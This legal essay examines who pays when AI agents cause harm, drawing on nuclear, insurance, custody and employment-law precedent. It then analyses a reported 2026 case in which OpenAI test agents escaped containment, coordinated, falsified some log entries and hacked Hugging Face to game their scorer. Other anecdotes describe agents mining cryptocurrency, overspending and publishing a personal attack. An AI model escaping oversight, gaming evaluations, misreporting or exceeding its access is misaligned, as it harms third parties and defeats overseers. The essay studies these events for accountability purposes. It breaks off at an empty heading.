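The best-known claim for damage on the ground concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite carrying a small nuclear reactor. Soviet controllers normally sent such reactors into a higher orbit at the end of a mission, where they would stay for centuries, but this time the manoeuvre failed. On 24 January 1978 the satellite broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a vast area of the Northwest Territories and neighbouring provinces. Nobody was hurt, but Canadian and American teams spent months searching for the pieces, some of which were radioactive enough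 to kill.

The search and clean-up cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out most of what it would have spent anyway, such as the regular pay of its armed forces. The Convention covers death, injury and damage to property, and the debris had fallen mostly on empty land. Canada argued that radioactive material damaged property if it made land unfit for use, and that it could therefore recover the cost of removing the material. It also complained that the Soviet Union had given it no warning that the satellite was about to fall and had been slow to answer questions about the reactor.

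In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed, without admitting liability, to pay Canada C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed and a little over a fifth of its total cost. The settlement left open whether clean-up costs count as damage under the Convention. No court could make the Soviet Union pay, so even absolute liability gave Canada only a basis for negotiating.

A similar treaty for AI would help victims when an agent enters their systems from abroad, since governments are easier to find than anonymous users and rarely go bankrupt. It would also give governments a reason to supervise their developers. But an agent running on rented computers in several countries might have no obvious launching state, unlike the satellite that fell on Canada.

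### Applying the nuclear model to AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes rules for developers of the most capable AI models that follow nuclear law closely. The rules would cover a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault and up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance.

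Insurance would help with the judgment-proof problem, and Trout gives another reason for requiring it. The developers who move fastest are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger, so possible damages years from now will not worry them much. A premium would influence them more because they must pay it now.

The argument for the cap is weaker. Trout suggests that raising it far above $200 billion would probably make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care. In Shavell's model, reducing a dangerous activity is one of the main benefits of strict liability. Trout's better argument is that AI may bring large benefits to people who do not pay for them, so making developers bear every loss could lead to too little AI development. Legislators could account for those benefits openly by subsidising useful research, instead of leaving disaster victims to bear part of their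 losses.

Channelling is also hard to copy for AI. Nuclear law makes the company that runs a reactor liable and exempts the company that built it. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers both builds and runs it, so it would be liable under the same rule. But if a hospital downloads a model and runs it, the hospital is the operator, and the rule would exempt the developer. Trout would hold the developer liable because it usually knows more about the model and can do more to prevent harm. That is sensible for faults in the original model, but making only the developer liable would also protect a customer who had removed the safeguards.

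### Few reactors, many copies

The retrospective premiums work because 95 reactors share the cost and a meltdown at one does not cause meltdowns at the others. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. If five of them shared a $200 billion loss, each would owe $40 billion, compared with $158 million for a reactor. One flaw may also affect every copy of a model at once. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) warns that many businesses may depend on agents from a few developers, so the failure of one model could harm them all together. Insurers make money by covering losses that mostly happen at different times, so they would have to treat the failure of a popular model like a hurricane, which causes many losses at once.

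The 1-in-400 estimate for reactors concerned core damage, which engineers could describe before they knew how often it would happen. Trout's 2025 study finds that insurers generally price such recognised dangers well, even when the odds are uncertain, but do badly with dangers they have not considered. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped with Covid-19. Business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it.

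Since the break-in at Hugging Face, people have recognised the danger that an agent will escape from a test and enter another company's computers. Insurers can use their experience with human hackers to estimate what such break-ins cost, but they have no comparable guide to what a more capable agent might do.

AI systems are easier to test than reactors. Nobody can melt down a power station as an experiment, but testers can attack a running AI system cheaply and repeatedly, as Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. An insurer could require such tests before selling a policy and repeat them whenever the developer changed the model. The results would show how often the model failed under the kinds of attack tried, which is useful for pricing routine accidents but much less so for an unprecedented disaster.

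### What insurers will cover

At first, many businesses had cover for AI by accident, because their general policies did not mention it. Insurers have begun to remove that cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

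Other firms now sell the missing cover. Trout lists Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The last of these, which has an interest in the market's growth, has employed Trout since the research on insurance was finished. The firms mostly serve businesses that sell or use AI and want to reassure customers. A policy that pays when a chatbot gives a customer bad advice is useful, but it does little for the victims of an escaped agent.

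According to Trout, the largest AI developers cannot buy enough insurance even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million in coverage that every large American nuclear site must carry.

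In a 2025 study, Trout warned against a law requiring a wide range of AI businesses to carry around $100 million of insurance. Insurers would compete to cover small, frequent claims and could exclude catastrophes. Large companies would probably use a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its own parent, which would leave the risk within the group and add no independent inspector. Trout would instead require a few leading developers to buy large amounts of cover for named catastrophes, and would not accept captives. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, so that each had a financial reason to check the others' safeguards.

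That proposal takes the most useful part of the nuclear system, but the companies would have to open their models to inspectors who answer partly to their competitors, and AI developers usually compete more fiercely than utilities in different regions do. An independent staff with strict confidentiality duties would help. Strict liability would also help, because under negligence courts often judge a company against normal practice in its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could save money by keeping standards low.

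Some losses would still be too large for any insurer. Trout is designing a federal backstop for AI disasters that cost more than about $10 billion, and concedes that a badly designed one would simply subsidise AI companies. Weil and colleagues propose larger punitive damages for developers that create uninsurable risks. Suppose an agent did $1 million of harm but had a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $500 billion. The expected harm from that larger disaster is $500 million, and a court could charge for it while the developer could still pay. But a judge would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred. A backstop financed by fees needs a similar estimate, but a regulator could set the fee before any accident and revise it every year.

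## Escaped detainees and employees who exceed their orders

An escaped prisoner decides whether to steal a boat, and an employee decides whether to obey orders. Because they are people, either can commit a wrong and owe damages for it, unlike an ox or a reactor. But escaped prisoners and junior employees seldom have much money, so their victims look for someone else to sue. A custodian may have to pay for carelessly letting a prisoner escape, while an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer was careful.

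### Seven young offenders on an island

On the night of 21 September 1962, three officers were in charge of young offenders from a Borstal, an institution that held people aged 15 to 20 and tried to reform them. They were on Brownsea Island in Poole Harbour, on the south coast of England. According to the later legal claim, the officers disobeyed their instructions and went to bed. Seven of the offenders took a yacht, ran it into another moored nearby, then boarded the second yacht and damaged it further. The second yacht's owners sued the Home Office, the government department responsible for the officers.

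In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), the House of Lords decided only whether the officers could owe the owners a duty of care if these allegations were true, and held by four votes to one that they could. The Home Office accepted that it would have to pay if its officers were liable.

The Home Office had argued that nobody is liable for the wrongs of an adult who is not their employee and is not acting for them. Lord Reid replied that the claim was about the officers' own carelessness. The trainees' choice to steal a boat did not break the causal link between that carelessness and the damage, provided the choice was very likely and not merely foreseeable. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, for example, but winning is not probable.

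Reid relied on a Scottish case from 1889, in which a promoter advertised that a balloon would land at a recreation ground. It landed in a farmer's field, and the crowd that rushed to see it ruined the crops. The court allowed the claim against the promoter to proceed because he should have expected the crowd to do this. The officers should likewise have expected trainees on an island with many moored boats to take one and steer it badly, especially as five of the seven had escaped from Borstals before. Reid did not think it mattered whether an act was innocent or criminal if it was likely to happen.

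Lord Diplock held that the officers owed a duty only to people whose property was near the place of detention and likely to be stolen or damaged by a fugitive trying to avoid recapture. An escape adds that danger to the general risk of crime, which everyone runs and which includes crime by people whom prisons have released on time. Victims of crime can normally sue only the criminal, and Lord Diplock thought it would be arbitrary to compensate a burglary victim merely because the burglar was an escapee. The duty covered the owner of a yacht moored off the island, but it would not cover someone the same trainee burgled in London a month later.

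Borstal officials gave trainees some freedom because they believed it helped to reform them, and Diplock also thought courts should interfere only if no reasonable person could hold that belief. One open Borstal with about 290 trainees had 172 escapes in a year. A county court had found the authorities there negligent for keeping a trainee who had already escaped three times, but Diplock thought that decision was wrong. This deference would not protect the officers on Brownsea Island if they had ignored their orders.

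### What a custodian of AI agents would owe

A victim could use the same reasoning against a developer whose agent escaped (a later section covers negligence claims over the 2026 break-in). The claim would concern the developer's own carelessness, so the court would not have to decide whether the agent had done anything wrong. A careful developer would not be liable, unlike the keepers of the bolting horses in *Mirvahedy*. Lord Morris stressed that an escape would not by itself prove a lack of care.

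Diplock's limit needs more adjustment, because an agent can reach a server in Singapore about as easily as one next door. His reasoning also depended on what an escapee was likely to take, and that part carries over better than distance. An agent that leaves its test network may look for passwords, computing power or files that help with its task. A court could hold that the developer owes a duty to the owners of systems the agent can reach that contain these things. Someone harmed months later by a copy of the agent might still fall outside the duty, even though the damage grows over time as the agent copies itself.

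AI developers should not get the protection that Lord Diplock gave the Borstal system. He deferred to the Home Office because Parliament had given it the job of weighing the detainees' reform against the risk to neighbours, and a company deciding how tightly to confine its own agent has no such mandate.

### Detours, frolics and disobedience

To hold an employer vicariously liable, the victim must show that an employee, or someone in a similar position, committed a wrong that was closely enough connected with the job.

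*WM Morrison Supermarket plc v Various Claimants* (2020), by the barristers' chambers 1 Crown Office Row, traces the last requirement to *Joel v Morison* (1834). An employee driving his master's cart had knocked down a pedestrian in the City of London, where the master said the cart had no reason to be. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the driver had merely gone out of his way while on the master's business, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own". The jury found for the pedestrian. Lawyers now call the smaller departure a *detour*.

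An employer can be liable for what an employee does even when the employee disobeys orders. In 1862 an English court held a bus company liable when one of its drivers pulled across the road to obstruct a rival's bus. The company had forbidden its drivers to do this, but the driver was still doing his job, though badly.

### The drunken sailor

Seaman Lane's conduct was harder to describe as part of his job. In March 1963 his ship, the US Coast Guard's *Tamaroa*, was under repair in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn. Lane, who had a spotless record, came back drunk from shore leave just after midnight. On his way along the dock wall, he turned three large wheels that controlled the valves letting water into the dock's tanks, each about twenty times. He mumbled to two crewmates that he had turned some valves, but neither did anything. Within an hour the ship had slid off its blocks and hit the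 wall, and parts of the dock had sunk. The dock's owner sought $750,000 from the government, according to Leagle's *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*.

In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (1968), the government argued that an employee acts within the job only if he is trying, at least in part, to serve his employer. Judge Henry Friendly of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed that Lane, a Coast Guard seaman, had no such purpose when he flooded the dock, but still held the government liable. Courts had already stretched the purpose test a long way. In 1936, one held a shipowner liable for a drunken boatswain who punched a sleeping sailor while ordering him to get up, because the boatswain might have thought he was serving the ship.

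Friendly also rejected the economic argument for liability. He thought the dock's owner could have prevented the accident more easily by fitting locks to the valves, which most modern dry docks already had. He based liability on fairness instead, reasoning that a business cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents "characteristic of its activities", and that sailors coming back drunk is characteristic of running a ship. It was enough that crew members crossing the dock might foreseeably do some kind of damage despite every reasonable precaution, even if nobody could have foreseen that Lane would turn those wheels.

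The government would not have to pay, he said, if Lane had set fire to the bar where he was drinking or caused a traffic accident on the way back, because anyone in Brooklyn might have done the same. Nor would it have to pay if Lane had recognised the dock's security guard as his wife's lover and shot him, because the shooting would have come from Lane's domestic life.

### The auditor with a grudge

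Andrew Skelton worked in internal audit at Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, and resented a warning for minor misconduct. In November 2013 Morrisons asked him to send payroll data on its entire workforce to its outside auditors. He did so but kept a copy, which he put on a public website early the next year. He also sent it anonymously to three newspapers, pretending to be a concerned member of the public who had found it. The newspapers did not publish it, and one alerted Morrisons. Skelton went to prison, and some of the employees whose data he had leaked sued the company.

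Two lower courts held Morrisons vicariously liable for the leak, although the trial judge found that it was not directly responsible. The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). The court asked whether the leak was so closely connected with Skelton's authorised tasks that it could fairly be treated as part of his ordinary work. He was authorised to send the data only to the auditors. His job gave him the opportunity to leak it, but that was not enough to make Morrisons liable. As the chambers 5RB reports, the court distinguished employees who further their employer's business, "however misguidedly", from those who pursue only their own interests.

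Friendly might have decided Skelton's case differently. A company that lets employees handle everyone's payroll data runs a characteristic risk that one of them will misuse it, and Skelton's grudge came from work rather than his home life. Lane would probably have been outside his employment under the English test, since he was not serving the Coast Guard in any way. The English test gives most weight to the purpose of the employee's act, while Friendly gave most weight to the risks that come with the business.

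### Lior's case for treating AI as an employee

Lior argues that courts should hold whoever directs an AI system liable for the harm it does, as they hold employers liable for harm done by employees. The system is completely "judgment-proof" because it owns nothing, and the law can influence only the person behind it. That person chooses, trains and monitors the system, decides how much to use it, and can insure against the harm.

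Lior thinks this works better than product liability, because a victim who sues over an American product usually has to prove a defect. Proving a design defect normally requires pointing to a reasonable alternative that would have been safer, which is difficult when nobody can explain why the system acted as it did. A manufacturer can often satisfy its duty to warn easily, by attaching a long list of warnings. Lior also rejects the animal analogy, as discussed earlier, and thinks the analogy with slaves adds only its history to employment law. Treating AI systems like children would also help victims less, since American parents are generally liable only for careless supervision.

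The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is instead an instrument of the person who uses it. Lior points out that the Restatement's comment on programs describes them "at present", and would amend it.

Deciding who counts as the employer is a bigger problem. Lior's candidates include the owner, the operator, the designer and the person who trained the system. In one example, an algorithm makes discriminatory recommendations. If the company using the algorithm chose what it should optimise, that company alone is responsible, but if the designer built in the choice, the company and the designer might share responsibility. An agent that runs on a developer's model, uses a software firm's tools and follows a customer's instructions could have three employers.

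### A wrong that nobody committed

An employer is vicariously liable only if its employee is liable. If a delivery driver takes every reasonable care and still hits a child who runs into the road, the driver has committed no wrong, and the employer owes nothing. An AI system has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a wrong. On that view, a company that replaces its drivers with software would escape vicarious liability for every accident.

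Lior would drop the requirement and call the human principal's liability primary. The label should not matter to the victim, but it might matter to the company, because an insurance policy may cover vicarious liability but exclude primary liability. A more serious problem is that the company would have to pay even for the child who ran in front of a faultlessly driven van. Shavell's argument about activity levels may justify that result, but employment law does not, because an employer would owe nothing if the driver were human.

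A second approach, fictional attribution, keeps the requirement and pretends that a human being did what the AI system did. The court asks whether that person would have committed a wrong. If a human contractor who deleted a client's backups without checking would be negligent, a company whose agent does the same is liable. In a related proposal in 2024, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued that the law should hold AI systems to objective standards of conduct because they have no intentions. This gives a company no advantage from replacing people with software.

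It can be hard to decide which human to compare an agent with. An agent can read a 2,000-page manual before it touches anything, but nobody would expect that of a human contractor with an hour to spare. Comparing the agent with an ordinary contractor would therefore excuse mistakes it could easily have avoided. Some wrongs also require intention, such as knowingly entering a computer without permission. A court could infer a purpose from the agent's records, but the court would be describing a pattern of behaviour and might know nothing about the system's inner workings.

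Supporters of *law-following AI* would instead give the agent real duties. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in 2025 that the law could require AI agents to obey it without making them legal persons. Developers would have to design agents to refuse to break the law, even when a user asks. An agent that broke into a server would then have breached a duty, and its principal could be held liable for the breach. Unlike the European Parliament's electronic person, the agent would not need property or rights.

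A legislature would probably have to create those duties and decide which laws an agent must follow when it works in several countries. The proposal is more useful for preventing harm than for compensating people for it. Courts can use the fiction about a human employee without waiting for a new kind of legal actor, and they already judge people by what a reasonable person would have done.

### Whether a disobedient agent is on a frolic

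Lior believes that an AI system can never act outside the scope of its employment, because it has a single purpose and is excessively loyal to the person it serves. This describes many systems in 2020 reasonably well, but not the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency without being asked.

Most disobedient agents are more like the bus driver of 1862. Suppose a company tells an agent to repair its website and not to touch a supplier's server, but the agent breaks into the server to get a password that would speed up the repair. The agent is furthering the company's business, however misguidedly, so the company would be liable even under the English test if a court treated the agent as an employee.

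An agent that mines cryptocurrency for no reason connected with its task looks like an employee on a frolic under *Morrisons*. But that decision depended on Skelton's private interests, and an agent has no private life. Its behaviour comes from its training, its instructions, its tools and what it reads while working. Companies supply most of these, so Friendly's approach fits better. If agents are known to develop aims that nobody gave them, that is a characteristic risk of running agents, as sailors' drunkenness was of running a ship.

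It still matters whose activity the risk belongs to. A bakery that uses an agent to order flour is running an agent, but if the agent breaks into a computer, few people would call that a characteristic risk of baking. The company that trained the model and sells access to it is a more natural defendant, and Friendly's test supports making it pay even though the bakery gave the instruction.

### Keeping fault in the analysis

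Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would instead divide responsibility according to how the user and the agent worked together. A court would use the agent's log of instructions, messages and actions to classify the step that caused the harm. If the user controlled each step, ordinary product law would apply. If the agent chose an unauthorised way of doing what the user wanted, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose customer is not usually liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent substituted an aim of its own, which Yao calls "a computational frolic", the user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

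Yao's example of an unauthorised method comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. A man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) while he slept. He said he could not pay that, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would not treat a request for meetings as permission to spend that much. The developer might be liable if the agent had no spending cap and did not have to ask the user before making commitments for him. A user who had knowingly given the agent full authority to sign contracts would bear part of the blame.

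The most difficult example resembles Skelton's vendetta. In February 2026 a volunteer software maintainer reported that an agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly let it submit code and write a blog, given it few instructions, and not reviewed the post. Yao would examine each stage separately. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given the agent and whether they had ignored warnings. The developer's would depend on whether the system required anyone to approve such a post. Under *Morrisons* the operator would be in a weaker position than the supermarket was, because the agent, unlike Skelton, had permission to publish.

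The four approaches give different results when an agent enters a supplier's server. The first two rows assume that a court treats the agent as an employee of the business using it.

| | The agent breaks in to finish its task | The agent breaks in to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody wanted |
|---|---|---|
| *Morrisons* | The business pays | The business probably owes nothing |
| *Bushey* | The business pays | The business pays if this is a characteristic risk of its activity |
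| Lior | Whoever counts as the principal pays | Whoever counts as the principal pays |
| Yao | User and developer pay according to fault | The developer pays, and the user owes nothing |

Yao's method gives developers clear features to build. An agent should ask for confirmation before any step that is irreversible, expensive or likely to affect strangers. It should also show how uncertain its advice is, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident records. A court can check for these features more easily than it can judge whether a model's output was reasonable.

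But the method makes a stranger's claim depend too much on the agent's reasons. The supplier suffers the same break-in in both columns of the table, yet has to prove fault in only one. The developer's liability for a frolic may also be less strict than it sounds, since American courts usually require proof that a safer design was available. And the user or the developer holds the log needed to decide the case. Yao would let courts hold missing or doctored records against whoever controlled them, which helps if the victim can identify whose agent it was.

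## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026

The victim of an escaped agent usually depends on the developer for evidence, because the developer holds the logs. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a long account of what its staff had noticed and when, and let outside researchers read many of the logs. This evidence makes the case a good test of existing American law, which has no special liability rule for escaped software.

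### From the first warning to the disclosure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software, and had turned off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and did not plan to release it.

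There had been signs of trouble since the spring. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent uses a shared internal system to leave a message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | Staff trace suspicious network activity to ExploitGym but advise that the run need not stop |
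| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of the shared system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests on a rebuilt system |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
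| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, and a week after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing which model had driven it.

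OpenAI gave a longer list of the agents' actions: they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials for several of its services and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later said that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 separate actions, according to a reconstruction quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

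Two researchers from the independent evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI tools to read them, though they describe those tools as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries that agents had falsified, though only on a small scale, so a court that relies on an agent's logs will need some way to check them.

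Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test answers. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. In their recorded reasoning, agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, and joined in anyway.

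OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It kept the model in restricted storage instead of deleting it, which also preserved evidence. It has since isolated its tests more strictly and begun to monitor models' written reasoning during training and evaluation. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

Anthropic and Meta have also said that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

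### A negligence claim by Hugging Face

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, that OpenAI breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates.

California courts define the duty broadly. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a lorry driver stopped beside a motorway to eat a snack. A pickup truck veered off the road and hit the lorry, killing the pickup's driver. The state's Supreme Court asked only whether stopping beside a motorway is the kind of conduct that can lead to collisions, and left the details of the accident to the jury. Under that approach, a court would ask whether testing hacking agents without adequate containment can lead to break-ins, which it plainly can.

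The details matter again when the jury decides whether OpenAI was careless and whether the harm was too remote, because a lot depends on how broadly one describes the harm, as in the two British burns cases that Huberman contrasts. Almost anyone could have foreseen that an agent built to attack software might attack a computer outside the test, but hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organise themselves and break into another company to find out how their test was scored. To argue that the harm was hard to foresee, OpenAI's lawyers could quote Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

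The broad description fits this case better because the same precautions would have guarded against both versions. A developer can isolate an agent better, monitor it more closely and be ready to stop the experiment without knowing why the agent might leave or whose computers it will enter. But a court could make the description too broad. If it were enough to foresee that AI might do some kind of harm, every accident would be foreseeable, and the foreseeability test would no longer protect any developer.

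The dates in the table are Hugging Face's best evidence that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI staff knew on 27 June that agents were misusing the shared system, and let the test continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of it, and OpenAI resumed testing two days later. OpenAI can answer that it rebuilt the system in between, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the system's maker. The agents then found a second flaw that nobody knew about. Hugging Face would reply that OpenAI was like an owner who mends a fence but does nothing about an animal that keeps looking for gaps. OpenAI's ignorance of the second flaw, which Hart thought might excuse it, counts for less because its agents had already got out once.

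By 7 July OpenAI had reason to know what its agents tended to do, even if it could not know which flaw they would use next. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. Hugging Face could not use the new monitoring to prove negligence, because California's Evidence Code excludes evidence of precautions taken after an accident, so that defendants are not discouraged from making repairs. But Hugging Face could show that better monitoring was already possible, since OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning of its internal coding agents at the time. According to NPR, OpenAI has also admitted that it did not monitor agents in ways its own researchers thought important.

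OpenAI might also argue that other developers took no more care. American courts treat industry practice as relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

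OpenAI's position on causation is weak, since the break-in would not have happened if the tests had stopped on 5 July. OpenAI could try to reduce the damages by arguing that Hugging Face was partly at fault, because the agents exploited flaws in its data processing. California reduces a claimant's damages in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault.

The type of loss could be the hardest part of the claim. Hugging Face had to hire forensic specialists, replace credentials and rebuild machines. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost customers when a leaking gas storage facility drove thousands of residents from their homes near Los Angeles. The state's Supreme Court unanimously refused to let the businesses claim in negligence for purely economic loss. Hugging Face is better placed, because the agents altered its own machines and a court might treat rebuilding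 them as repairing damaged property. The cost of investigating what the agents had copied is harder to treat as property damage. Hugging Face might also have a claim in contract, because OpenAI was its customer. That would avoid the problem, but the option would not be open to a victim with no such relationship.

### How one escape affects the next case

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the reasoning in the earlier fence example as a formula. If *B* is the burden of taking a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the resulting loss, failing to take the precaution is negligent when *B < P × L*.

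Suppose pausing a test costs a developer $500,000 and an escape would do $10 million of harm. If the chance of an escape appears to be 1%, the expected harm is $100,000, and a reasonable developer continues the test. If agents have recently escaped from similar tests and the chance now appears to be 20%, the expected harm is $2 million, and continuing the same test is negligent.

OpenAI passed through several of these stages before anyone outside the company knew of a problem. In early May it could have called an escape a theoretical risk. By the end of the month a team had seen agents on the internet without permission, and by 5 July the company knew that agents could take over an internal system. The harm to Hugging Face was the first incident to become public, but it came after the first escape.

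Other developers have had the same warning since OpenAI published its findings. A company whose agents break out of a similar test in 2027 could hardly argue that the escape was unforeseeable, even if its own agents had caused no earlier incidents. Negligence is stricter than the rule for domestic animals, which requires that the keeper actually know of the danger, because it also covers dangers a reasonable developer would have discovered. This should encourage companies to read each other's incident reports, but it also gives them a reason not to publish their own.

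Ordinary negligence law can therefore handle this incident fairly well, mainly because OpenAI disclosed so much. It would work less well if a developer kept quiet, or if an agent escaped from a test that met every standard of the day. In the second case, the developer would owe nothing unless the court treated the test as abnormally dangerous.

### What California's AB 316 changes

OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). That description may be accurate, but it is no longer a defence in California, where Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

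AB 316 prevents a developer from arguing that its agent's deliberate act broke the link between the developer's carelessness and the harm. Defendants have made the same argument about other people's deliberate acts. It failed in *Dorset Yacht*, but courts sometimes accept it.

AB 316 does not make developers strictly liable. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim, and the law expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Hugging Face would have to show that it suffered a kind of loss that negligence law compensates and that OpenAI was careless.

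Courts may find it hard to separate the two kinds of argument. A developer cannot argue that it is not responsible because the agent decided to act, but it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to act that way. Much of the evidence for the second argument would also be evidence that the agent acted on its own. A judge could admit this evidence and tell the jury to consider only what the developer should have expected, though jurors may find that distinction difficult.

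### Trespass and computer crime

Trespass to chattels is the American name for trespass to goods, and courts have applied it to computers since the 1990s. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using a program that visited eBay's website about 100,000 times a day to collect auction prices. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness, and the rule against recovering pure economic loss is less of an obstacle because the case concerns the claimant's own property.

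The claimant must show some harm to the computer. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six rounds of emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim by four votes to three, because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. Hugging Face could probably show harm to the machines it had to rebuild, but it might fail to show harm for a dataset that agents only copied.

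Intention is the larger obstacle because OpenAI, unlike Bidder's Edge, which meant its program to visit eBay, did not mean its agents to visit Hugging Face. American law also treats a result as intended if the defendant knew that it was substantially certain to follow. OpenAI's warnings indicated that another escape was more likely, but they are far from proving that anyone there thought a break-in at another company was practically certain.

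The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act raises the same difficulty. It is mainly a criminal statute, but it lets victims sue if they can show, among other things, a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Unlike negligence law, it expressly counts the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring the system as loss, so Hugging Face would have little trouble proving it. The agents also used other people's login credentials, which is a standard form of unauthorised access.

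The relevant offences require the defendant to access the computer intentionally. The Morris worm ruling kept that requirement and removed only the need to prove that the defendant intended damage. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted access to Hugging Face's private systems.

A claimant could try to attribute the agents' purposes to OpenAI. METR's evidence would help, since a human employee who wrote that an attack was outside the assignment and then joined it would clearly have acted intentionally. But the statute refers to persons, and courts tend to read criminal laws narrowly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court refused to apply the statute to a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for a bribe, because he was entitled to use the database. A court that is cautious about applying the statute to human misuse is unlikely to find that a company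 intended what its software did.

Another possibility is wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one believes is highly probable. OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts they received but underestimated what they found, which looks more like carelessness. If a developer instead discovered its agents inside another company's network and left them running, the access would be intentional from then on.

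Congress also excluded civil claims under the Act for the negligent design of software. The Act therefore covers Hugging Face's losses, but OpenAI probably did not have the intention it requires. A negligence claim does not require intention, but it may not cover all the losses. AB 316 does not solve either problem because it only removes a defence. Hugging Face would still have to prove intention under the Act, and its economic losses would still not count as property damage in a negligence claim.

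### California's lawsuit

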